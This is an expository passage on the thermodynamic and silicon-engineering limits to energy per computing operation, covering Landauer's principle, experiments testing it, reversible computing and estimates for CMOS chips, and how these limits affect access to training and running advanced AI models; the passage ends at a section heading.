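# Physical limits on energy per operation and their effect on who can run advanced AI

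## What energy per operation is and why it bears on access to AI

Energy per operation is the energy a computer uses for one step of arithmetic, nearly all of which becomes heat. Engineers have been reducing it since the 1940s, mostly by making transistors smaller. It matters for artificial intelligence because large AI models need enormous amounts of arithmetic, and physics limits how little energy each step can use.

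The existence of a physical minimum for energy per operation raises two questions. The first is how far today's AI chips are from that minimum, and from the nearer limit of what silicon engineering can do, and how fast they are approaching them. The second is who would gain if chips became many times more efficient. Far more organisations might be able to train and run the most capable models, or the few that already do might build bigger ones. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because even if chips can improve a great deal, the largest buyers could get most of the benefit.

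### Operations, joules and bits

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying and adding them. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Energy is measured in joules, and a watt is one joule per second. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by the watts it uses therefore gives its operations per joule (FLOP/J), the usual measure of energy efficiency.

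The H100, a data-centre chip that the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022, makes a convenient example. At launch NVIDIA (2022) rated it at 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and it draws up to 700 watts. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, do the division:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 700 J/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J

Turned upside down, that is about 0.7 picojoules per operation, a picojoule being a trillionth of a joule.

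The words "on 16-bit numbers" matter here because a figure for FLOP/J means little without the precision. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic less exact but reduces the energy it takes. FP16 uses sixteen bits and FP8 uses eight. The H100 supports two versions of FP8, both of which use one bit for the sign. One uses four bits for the number's scale and three for its digits; the other uses five and two, which covers a wider range in coarser steps. With either version, the H100's rated speed doubles to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which at the same 700 watts makes about 2.9 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

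AI developers have shrunk the common number formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and little or no room remains to shrink them further, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

All these figures are also peaks. A working chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so it achieves only a share of its peak speed, called its utilisation. To estimate training costs, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35% for the main stage of training, on a variant of the H100 with slower memory and links. If a chip draws close to full power while it waits, a utilisation of 25% cuts its real FLOP/J to about a quarter of the rated figure.

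### How a chip turns electricity into heat

A transistor is a switch controlled by the electric charge on one of its parts, the gate. To change the transistor's state, the circuit charges or discharges both the gate and the wire that leads to it. Both act as small capacitors, which store charge. The energy in a capacitor is ½CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage.

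Almost no present chips recover the energy stored in a capacitor. When the charge drains away, it heats the circuit's resistance, as a current heats the element of a kettle. Charging the capacitor from a constant-voltage supply wastes about the same amount again. The chip loses this energy each time a bit flips from 0 to 1 and back, whether or not anyone needed the result.

On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and chips run at roughly 0.7 volts, so ½CV² for a centimetre of wire is about 0.5 picojoules. That is close to the 0.6 picojoules that Ho and colleagues list for sending one bit across a chip. They list about 0.15 picojoules for the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from a separate memory chip. They offer these figures as illustrations, not exact values, but they imply that fetching one 16-bit number from memory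 would take about 80 picojoules, roughly five hundred times as much as computing with it. A chip can therefore average 0.7 picojoules per operation only if it uses each number it fetches many times.

The formula also shows that engineers can reduce the energy by shortening wires, making transistors smaller, or lowering the voltage. Lowering the voltage is the most attractive option because the energy depends on its square, so half the voltage means a quarter of the energy. But if the voltage is too low, a transistor no longer switches cleanly between on and off. Transistors also leak a little current while idle, a smaller loss in modern designs.

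### Physical limits, engineering limits and present practice

A physical limit on computing follows from the laws of nature and applies whatever the machine is made of. The best known is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

An engineering limit applies only to a particular technology. For AI, that technology is CMOS, the silicon transistor technology behind almost all present chips, and its limit depends on factors such as the lowest workable voltage and the shortest practical wire. Thermodynamics alone is not enough to derive such a limit, which has to come from highly uncertain estimates of what designers could achieve. The estimate by Ho and colleagues assumes that a chip discards its signal energy each time it switches, so it does not apply to reversible computing, an approach that tries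 to recover most of that energy.

Present practice is the energy per operation of chips now on sale, either as stated on the data sheet or as measured in a working data centre, where it is higher. This is distinct from both the limit of CMOS and the Landauer limit. Most of the gap between today's chips and the Landauer limit may be beyond the reach of CMOS, but people often mistakenly treat the whole gap as improvement that chipmakers can expect to deliver.

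### What "running advanced AI" can mean

Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters over a vast body of data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at around 10²⁶ operations, and a chatbot's reply at around 10¹⁴. One training run therefore takes about as many operations as a trillion replies.

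Training a frontier model requires, above all, many chips working together and the money to pay for them. At 25% utilisation, an H100 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a final training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 110 million chip-hours, or about a month and a half on 100,000 chips. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run costs between about $170 million and $330 million. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, generating training data and basic research.

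Training also needs power, usually a lot of it in one place. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 drew about 4.8 megawatts during training in 2020, GPT-4 about 19 megawatts, and Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025, about 110 megawatts. Most of that rise came from using more chips, since the power each chip draws has grown by only a few percent a year.

When a company serves a model to other people, each reply costs little, but the total cost grows with the number of users and continues for as long as the service runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with around a billion users and a roughly even split that year between research and inference. That is about one watt of inference capacity per user, running day and night. A provider needs chips and power in proportion to how much its service is used, though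 it doesn't have to own either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent nearly all of their hardware.

A person or small firm that wants to run one copy of a model for private use needs a model whose developer has published its parameters, and is usually limited by memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits but leaves little space for the text it is working on. For models of about this size, NVIDIA sells a version of the H100 that links two cards with a total of 188 gigabytes.

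Memory speed matters too. In models that use all their parameters every time, the chip must read every parameter to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read 70 gigabytes of parameters about 48 times a second, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, uses about a third of one percent of the chip's 8-bit computing capacity. A company with many customers avoids most of this waste by reading the parameters once to serve dozens of requests. A lone user can't, so the chip's rated FLOP/J is a poor guide to the energy that user will need per word.

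### Two routes from energy to access

Energy per operation affects access to AI most obviously through the electricity bill. A chip that does twice as much computation per joule halves the electricity needed for a given job. This effect is small at present. Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth of the chip's purchase price. If chips became very cheap and electricity did not, the price of power would determine how much computation a fixed budget could buy, and the limit on FLOP/J would become a limit on FLOP per dollar.

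Energy per operation also affects access by determining how much computation a limited power supply can support. Suppose a data centre's connection is limited to 100 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that chips receive about 40% of the power such a building draws, with the rest going to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and losses. The roughly 41 megawatts that reach the chips can run about 59,000 H100s. Chips that do twice as many operations per joule would let the site do twice the computation for the same electricity bill.

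In the United States, the wait to connect to the grid limits data centres' power supply more than a shortage of energy does. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, and that the wait later rose to 55 months. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, has a commercial interest in promoting efficient chips. "Once you build, you're power-limited," he told an audience in March 2026, as quoted in RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics*, and he urged companies to judge their data centres by the tokens they produce at a fixed level of power.

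There are reasons to discount this somewhat. Developers who are willing to pay can often find power outside the queue, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. Ostrovsky argues that anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity. Lockwood (2026) points out in *GTC 2026 recap* that Huang's yardstick also leaves out the price of the hardware, and puts the initial outlay for a one-gigawatt site at about $10 billion. That figure may well be too low, which would strengthen the objection. Epoch AI (2026) estimates $58 billion for xAI's Colossus 2 site once it reaches its full 1.5 gigawatts, nearly four times as much per gigawatt. Lockwood adds that NVIDIA tends to price its chips by the value they bring the buyer, and guesses that its next generation could cost close to five times as much per watt as the current one. If so, much of the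 gain from better efficiency would go to NVIDIA, and a buyer short of money would benefit little.

It is hard to tell from falling prices which route has mattered more. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, as one would expect if the same advances, such as denser transistors and lower precision, drove both. The fact that AI became cheaper as chips became more efficient is therefore weak evidence that energy savings lowered the price.

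Small-scale users also have a fixed supply of power. A laptop can shed only so much heat, and a household circuit can carry only so much current, however cheap electricity is. The energy needed to perform each operation and fetch each parameter from memory therefore limits how fast a model can run at home, even if the user can spend more on electricity.

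## The thermodynamic minimum: theory and laboratory tests

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that a computer must release heat whenever it loses information. His argument rests on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall. Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. If there are W such states, all equally likely, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

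### From an erased bit to an amount of heat

A particle that can rest in either of two hollows separated by a barrier can store one bit, with the left hollow standing for 0 and the right for 1. If both values are equally likely, the memory has two possible states and an entropy of k ln 2. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left hollow regardless of where it started. This leaves one possible state, so the entropy falls to k ln 1, which is zero.

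The memory has lost k ln 2 of entropy, so its surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T of entropy when they absorb an amount of heat Q. Therefore:

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Physicists often give energies on this scale in units of kT, a measure of the energy of random thermal motion, which makes the limit 0.69 kT.

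The heat comes from losing the old value, not from changing the bit. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it loses no information, because the output is enough to determine the input. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs. Information is therefore lost unless the circuit keeps the inputs somewhere else.

Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed. At 77 kelvin, the boiling point of nitrogen, the minimum energy to erase a bit is about a quarter of what it is at room temperature, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat into the room. *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) shows that even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving.

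### A minimum for each operation

Turning this into a limit on FLOP/J requires an estimate of how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, makes this estimate for operations on 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, which erases about eight bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and the note rounds the total to ten. That gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

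Forethought estimates that the chips of early 2025 achieve about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three million, below the thermodynamic limit. That estimate is somewhat generous, since the H100 is rated at 2.9 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits, which makes the gap about seven orders of magnitude. Forethought expects the current kind of chip to improve by only about two orders of magnitude.

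Tkachenko, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, makes a similar estimate for 16-bit numbers. He gets a minimum of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, equivalent to about 17 erasures. He compares this with about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules on recent NVIDIA chips, again a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

These two estimates agree because they count in nearly the same way, so their agreement does little to confirm either. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) gives two extreme counts for an Intel server processor with 4.3 billion transistors. In one, every transistor loses a bit in each computation. In the other, a 64-bit computation loses only the 64 bits it overwrites. The two counts differ by a factor of 67 million. If processors kept doubling in efficiency every 1.57 years, as they did from 1946 to 2009, the choice of count would shift the date they reached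 the limit by about four decades. Demaine and colleagues expect the true count to fall between the two.

| What an operation loses | Bits erased | Minimum energy (J) | Maximum FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit number and a little more (Forethought) | 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| A 16-bit number (Tkachenko) | about 17 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| One bit at each of 1,000 gates (illustrative) | 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |

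With the last count, the H100 would be about five orders of magnitude from the limit instead of seven. The count could also be lower than ten. A model's parameters stay in memory after the chip has multiplied by them, so the copy in the arithmetic circuit is redundant, and a machine can in principle clear it without losing information. Ten erasures per operation is therefore a reasonable guess for a machine that discards its inputs as it goes, but physics doesn't require that many.

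The gap is wider for a chip running a model than for one at its rated peak. Tkachenko lists about 4 joules per token for Llama 65B, an older Meta model with 65 billion parameters. Each token takes about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations, so his minimum energy per operation implies a minimum of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token. His table gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is several times higher. Actual use is eight or nine orders of magnitude above either minimum, partly because a chip running a model spends so much energy fetching parameters.

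### Testing the limit one bit at a time

For about fifty years nobody tested Landauer's principle directly, because erasing a single bit releases so little heat. Physicists then learned to infer the heat from the motion of a tiny particle. If they know the forces on the particle and record its path, they can calculate the work those forces do and the heat the particle gives to its surroundings.

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) made a one-bit memory from a glass bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second created two energy wells with a barrier between them. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier by dimming the laser, pushed the bead towards one side by moving the water past it, and then raised the barrier again. They typically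 averaged over more than 600 cycles, with pushes lasting up to about 40 seconds. The average heat released fell as the cycles became slower, and levelled off at the Landauer limit.

The bead ended up in the wrong hollow at least 5% of the time. This complicates the comparison because an erasure that sometimes fails loses less information and so has a lower minimum. Bérut and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 0.37 kT at a 90% success rate. A computer would gain almost nothing by tolerating occasional errors, because by the same formula one failure in a thousand lowers the minimum by only about 1%.

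Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure with a higher barrier. Their memory was a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located the particle and a computer adjusted the voltages that pushed it, to imitate the force from a landscape with two hollows. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side, so it ended in a random hollow and two states were still possible. When they extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, erasure took 0.71 kT and the control took 0.05 kT, each with an uncertainty of 0.03. The control makes this a stronger test than the first, because it separates the energy needed to erase a bit from the energy needed to move the particle.

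Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested the limit on magnetic bits, the kind that hard disks use, rather than on beads in water. They made an array of nickel-iron magnets, each less than 100 nanometres across, and measured about 10,000 of them at a time with a laser. They swept magnetic fields back and forth, taking 20 minutes for a full sweep, and calculated the energy each magnet lost. Five trials at 300 kelvin gave an average of 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about twice the limit. Runs at temperatures between 300 and 400 kelvin gave 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. They attribute the excess mainly to slight misalignments among the magnets. Their result shows that a practical kind of memory can come within a small factor of the limit, but it is too imprecise to confirm Landauer's exact figure.

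Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021) reported a much more precise result in *Information and thermodynamics*. They used a microscopic silicon cantilever, a springboard that vibrates 1,270 times a second and loses little energy to the air. Slow erasures used 0.702 ± 0.006 kT, and all 2,000 attempts succeeded. Faster erasures, lasting a tenth of a second, used about 10% more energy than the limit.

The limit applies to averages. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, some individual cycles used less than 0.69 kT, and a few drew energy from the water, but random thermal motion made others use more. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) describes an experiment in which even the average was only 78% of the usual limit. The experimenters had cooled the memory, which lowered its limit, by adding a delay to the feedback that controlled it. Without the delay, the average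 returned to the usual limit, and with the opposite adjustment it rose to 120%. The 78% does not include the energy that the feedback equipment used.

All these tests leave out the energy used by the equipment. Jun and colleagues deliberately exclude the camera, computer and lighting, and Hong and colleagues exclude the energy needed to produce the magnetic fields. The laser in the 2012 experiment had a power of at least 15 milliwatts, so over 30 seconds it delivered about half a joule, more than 10²⁰ times the heat that the experimenters were trying to detect. Excluding the equipment is fair when testing a law about the memory itself. But a processor's energy use includes the energy used by whatever changes its bits, so these experiments are not evidence that a complete machine could approach the limit.

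The one-bit tests also involve isolated bits and no logic. A processor has to combine bits, send them along wires and synchronize billions of them, about a hundred million times faster than the cantilever experiment. One-bit tests can't measure the energy this takes.

The test closest to an ordinary chip did not reach the limit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements, precise enough to count single electrons, on silicon cells of the type used for a computer's main memory, which store each bit as charge on a capacitor. Erasure took more than the minimum energy even with effectively unlimited time. To reach the limit, a memory must start in balance with its surroundings and stay in balance throughout. The design of these cells prevents them from starting that way, so slowing down a conventional memory is not enough to reach the limit.

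### Reliability, speed and the clock

Thermal motion constantly jostles a stored bit and occasionally pushes it over the barrier. The average wait before this happens is roughly the time between attempts multiplied by e^(barrier/kT). In the experiment by Bérut and colleagues, the bead made about one attempt a second, so a barrier of 8 kT held it for around 3,000 seconds.

Electronic circuits are much faster, so thermal noise gets many more chances to flip a bit. If it got one chance every picosecond, a bit would need a barrier of about 45 kT to last a year on average. A chip with 100 billion such bits would need a barrier of about 70 kT to average a year between errors. If the chip lost that much energy as heat each time it switched a bit, it would use about 100 times the Landauer limit.

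A high barrier does not have to waste energy, though. Jun and colleagues used a barrier of 13 kT and still measured an average energy use close to 0.69 kT, because they raised and lowered the barrier slowly enough to recover nearly all the energy. Reliability takes a lot of energy in present chips because they discard the energy of each signal.

Even so, thermal noise accounts for only a small part of the gap. In 2014, Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies in computers at around 1,000 kT. An H100 uses about 170 million kT for a 16-bit operation, which equals the energy of 170,000 such switches. Very roughly, the energy of each switch accounts for three of the gap's seven orders of magnitude. The other four come from the number of switches a chip uses, or the equivalent energy it uses in wires and memory, for each bit that an operation has to lose.

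Speed adds a further cost. When something moves through a fluid, friction grows with its speed, so covering the same distance in half the time wastes twice as much energy. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, show that the least extra energy for a fast erasure follows this rule for a broad class of memories:

least work ≈ kT × (ln 2 + B/τ)

Here τ is the duration of the erasure and B is a time that depends on the device. B is small if the particle travels a short distance and moves easily. Proesmans and colleagues calculate that the extra work in earlier experiments was three to six times the least possible, so better control could have reduced the energy they used without slowing them down.

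Reducing friction helps, but Dago and Bellon (2021) found in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* that a cantilever with little friction also sheds heat slowly. It warms up during a fast erasure, as a gas does when compressed quickly, and a warmer memory takes more work to erase. According to their model, this part of the work never exceeds kT, about 44% above the Landauer limit. However, *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) reports that when fast erasures follow one another, the reset can leave the bit in the wrong state.

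The same paper suggests that the extra energy needed for speed could explain why today's fast devices use orders of magnitude more energy than the limit. This may explain much of the gap for particular devices, but physics does not seem to require so much extra energy. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, analysed an idealised bit stored as the presence or absence of a single electron. Their results suggest that the shortest time scale for erasing it is Planck's constant divided by 2πkT, about 25 femtoseconds at room temperature. A processor's clock cycle is roughly 10,000 times longer.

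The way computers are built also adds to their energy use. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". Stochastic thermodynamics is the study of heat and work in small systems changing quickly, far from equilibrium. Researchers in the field have produced several proofs that practical constraints force a machine to release more heat than Landauer's minimum.

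One such constraint is the clock. An engineer can tune a circuit to waste as little energy as possible for one particular mix of 0s and 1s, but it will generally waste more with any other mix. A clock makes the circuit repeat the same physical process at every tick while the mix of data changes, so the tuning cannot stay right. Another constraint is that chips handle bits separately. Two bits that are always equal hold only one bit of information between them, so erasing them together can release as little as 0.69 kT of heat. A chip that erases them independently releases at least twice that.

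These proofs show that the realistic minimum for a clocked machine made of many parts is above Landauer's, but not by how much, so they do not yet give a minimum for an AI chip. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins from genetic instructions, offer some reason for optimism. Wolpert and colleagues report that they operate within about ten times the Landauer limit.

### Computing without erasing

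Landauer's limit applies to losing information, so a computer that lost none could in principle go below it. Every step would have to be logically reversible, meaning that its inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs. The Toffoli gate is a standard example. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two, so the gate computes AND while keeping its inputs.

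The idea has some experimental support. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a review, describes a test in which a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT released only 0.01 kT. This is again a result for a single bit, and building a whole reversible chip is a separate problem.

The inputs that a reversible machine keeps soon fill its memory. To clear them without erasing anything, the machine can copy the answer to blank memory and then run the computation backwards, which returns its working memory to its original state. This roughly doubles the number of steps. The machine also needs room for the intermediate results. Demaine and colleagues note that the general methods for making any program reversible can square the memory a program needs or increase its running time exponentially. The number of gates grows only by a constant factor.

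Some programs are much easier to make reversible. Demaine and colleagues found that a common way of searching a network can be made reversible with at most a constant-factor increase in time and memory. A method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network can also be made fully reversible, but this multiplies the memory it needs by the number of points. They also describe a partly reversible version of a related method that combines matrices. It needs about as much time and memory as the ordinary version but reduces the number of erasures by a factor equal to the number of points.

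That compromise is relevant to AI because models spend most of their operations multiplying matrices. Demaine and colleagues did not analyse neural networks, but similar reasoning applies. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 2 × 10¹² operations and produces 10⁸ numbers. If the machine reversed all its intermediate steps and eventually overwrote only the results, it would erase one number for every 20,000 operations. Rounding would erase more, because it discards digits. Even so, the ceiling could be thousands of times higher than Forethought's 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, and Forethought acknowledges that reversible computing might exceed its figure.

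Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a machine with an endless supply of blank memory could store information while releasing almost no heat. But preparing the blank memory takes energy, which a fair account includes. Wolpert and colleagues similarly note that a single reversible run may require no energy, but overwriting the old input with a new one for the next run does.

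Tkachenko considers a different way to avoid the thermodynamic limit, using analog machines that would represent a model's numbers as physical quantities, such as the strength of a light signal. In one design, inference has to dissipate energy only to reset artificial neurons after each use. That takes at least about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token for a model like Llama 65B. In another design, the whole network settles gradually into the answer as its inputs change, and there is no thermodynamic minimum if the inputs change slowly enough.

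For training, however, Tkachenko derives a minimum of about 2NDkT for an analog network with N parameters and D training examples. The digital minimum is about 100NDkT, where N includes only the parameters that are active for each example. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so digital training could in principle use less energy than analog. Digital models are also easier to distribute, because anyone with the files can copy a trained model at almost no cost, whereas an analog model would be difficult to transfer out of the physical machine it was trained on. Both minimums are theoretical and give little indication of how much energy a working analog computer would use.

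Even a reversible machine would probably use more energy per operation the faster it runs. In the control experiment by Jun and colleagues, where no information was lost, the energy used was still inversely proportional to the time allowed. If a reversible chip behaves the same way, running it at half the speed halves the energy per operation, but the owner needs twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time. At present prices, the savings would not justify the extra chips. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth as much as the chip, so a buyer would pay for a second chip to save about a twentieth of the price of the first.

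## Engineering estimates of the limit for silicon chips

Chips now on sale discard the energy of every signal. Their limit therefore depends on how little energy a signal can carry and still work reliably, which is a question for engineers more than for thermodynamics. The main published estimate is the 2023 paper by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, which aims to find the most operations per joule that CMOS could ever achieve, to within an order of magnitude. Ho and colleagues add up the energy used by transistors and by wires:

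energy per operation = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

Q_S is the heat released each time a transistor switches, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch per operation. N is the number of wires that the chip charges per operation, L is their average length, C_L is their capacitance per unit length, and V is the supply voltage. The formula omits the usual factor of ½ because it includes the losses from both charging and discharging.

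Ho and colleagues apply the formula to 4-bit numbers at about room temperature. They use 4 bits because they want an upper limit on efficiency, and 4 bits is about the lowest precision at which anyone has trained a neural network.

### The energy used by transistors

To estimate Q_S, Ho and colleagues start from the Landauer limit and raise it by one or two orders of magnitude so that thermal noise rarely flips a switch. Earlier estimates of the minimum run from about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho and colleagues widen this range slightly, to between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or 0.03 to 1 attojoules (aJ).

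Current transistors use far more energy per switch than the limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such design has a switching energy of 30 to 50 aJ, based on a quantum-mechanical simulation that was not adjusted to fit measurements.

To estimate N_T, Ho and colleagues count the transistors in a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It has 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, which take 368 transistors in all. They round this down to 300, since designers can save a few transistors by optimising the circuit as a whole. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical chip switch in any clock cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation.

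A real chip also needs circuits to control the arithmetic. The H100 has 80 billion transistors running at 1.83 billion cycles a second, or about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of these (about 49,000) serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800, so the overhead is roughly a factor of ten. Their upper figure of 3,000 switches allows for that overhead and assumes that nearly all the transistors switch every time.

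### Why wires matter as much as transistors

Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it takes to switch. But making wires narrower and closer together barely changes their capacitance per centimetre, because the two effects cancel, and chips now contain kilometres of wire. A 2004 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that wires already used about half of a processor's switching power. Mamaluy and colleagues later gave a similar estimate, with wires and transistors each using up to about half.

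Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in every industry roadmap from 2007 to 2022. Engineers could lower it with a better insulator between the wires, but silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1, so this could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four. Many of the better insulators are also too brittle to survive manufacture. Thinner wires or wider spacing would also lower capacitance, but thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signals, and wider spacing makes the chip larger. Ho and colleagues nevertheless allow for a tenfold improvement, to 0.2 picofarads per centimetre, as an optimistic extreme.

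The estimate of wire length starts from the H100's power. If charging wires accounted for all 700 watts, at 1 volt and with a tenth of the transistors switching each cycle, each switching transistor would have to charge about 240 nanometres of wire. That is five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistor gates in the most advanced chips of the time. The estimate assumes this ratio will persist. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, projects that the spacing will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives the upper figure of 190 nanometres of wire. The lower figure, 12.5 nanometres, assumes a gate about as wide as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

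The 240-nanometre estimate is rough, but its two main simplifications happen to offset each other. Wires probably use only about half the power, which would halve the length. Present chips run at about 0.7 volts, and because the energy depends on the voltage squared, using that voltage would double the length.

### Why the voltage cannot fall much further

In theory, lowering the voltage would save the most energy. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.5 would halve the energy used by the wires, and going to 0.1 would divide it by 49.

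A transistor never turns off completely, which limits how far designers can lower the supply voltage. At room temperature, each 60 millivolts that the gate voltage drops below a level called the threshold cuts the current by at most a factor of ten. A threshold of 280 millivolts is enough to cut the current by a factor of more than ten thousand. If a designer lowers the threshold by 60 millivolts to suit a lower supply voltage, the idle transistor leaks ten times as much current. If the designer lowers the supply voltage but not the threshold, the gate voltage exceeds the threshold by less when the transistor is on, and the chip slows down.

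In theory a switch can work at 36 millivolts, but the current through an "on" transistor would then be only about four times the current through an "off" one. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved by the low voltage. *Synthesis of signal processing algorithms with constraints on minimal parallelism and memory* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Lower voltage causes more errors, and it takes energy to correct them, either with error-correcting codes or by repeating the calculation and taking a vote.

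Leakage sets a more practical minimum, because lowering the voltage slows a circuit and gives it longer to leak during each operation. In 2004 and 2005, Bo Zhai and colleagues studied multipliers and other circuits and put the most efficient voltage at around 0.2 volts. Below that, the extra leakage outweighs the saving. Ho and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate of 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current for the chip to run at a useful speed. They settle on a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

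Chipmakers' statements fit the upper half of that range better. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* puts the operating voltage of current transistors at about 1 volt and calls for new types that perform well at less than 0.3 volts. However, Lammers reports in the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest* that the newest transistors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, show a clear gain in performance per watt below 0.6 volts, so a little room remains to lower the voltage.

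### Why the model leaves out leakage

In the early 2000s, industry forecasters expected leakage to become the largest part of a processor's power within the decade. An older, flat transistor leaked about 10 nanoamps. Eighty billion of them at 0.65 volts would use 520 watts while idle, about three quarters of the H100's maximum power. Chipmakers avoided this in the 2010s by adopting the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of a raised channel and shuts off the current far more effectively. By Ho and colleagues' figures, eighty billion FinFETs would lose about 10 milliwatts to leakage.

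They expect future transistors to leak even less, perhaps 4 to 24 microwatts for a whole chip at 0.1 volts. A chip with 10¹⁶ FLOP/J would use about 10 milliwatts for switching even at a tenth of the H100's speed, so they treat leakage as negligible.

Treating leakage as negligible is reasonable at 0.5 volts but doubtful at 0.1, because a transistor designed for 0.1 volts needs a much lower threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts would increase leakage about a thousandfold. Eighty billion of today's FinFETs would then leak more than a watt, several times what the rest of the chip would use at the H100's speed and the model's average efficiency. Ho and colleagues say leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough, and they list a proper treatment of low voltages as future work.

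### The result, and a calculation by hand

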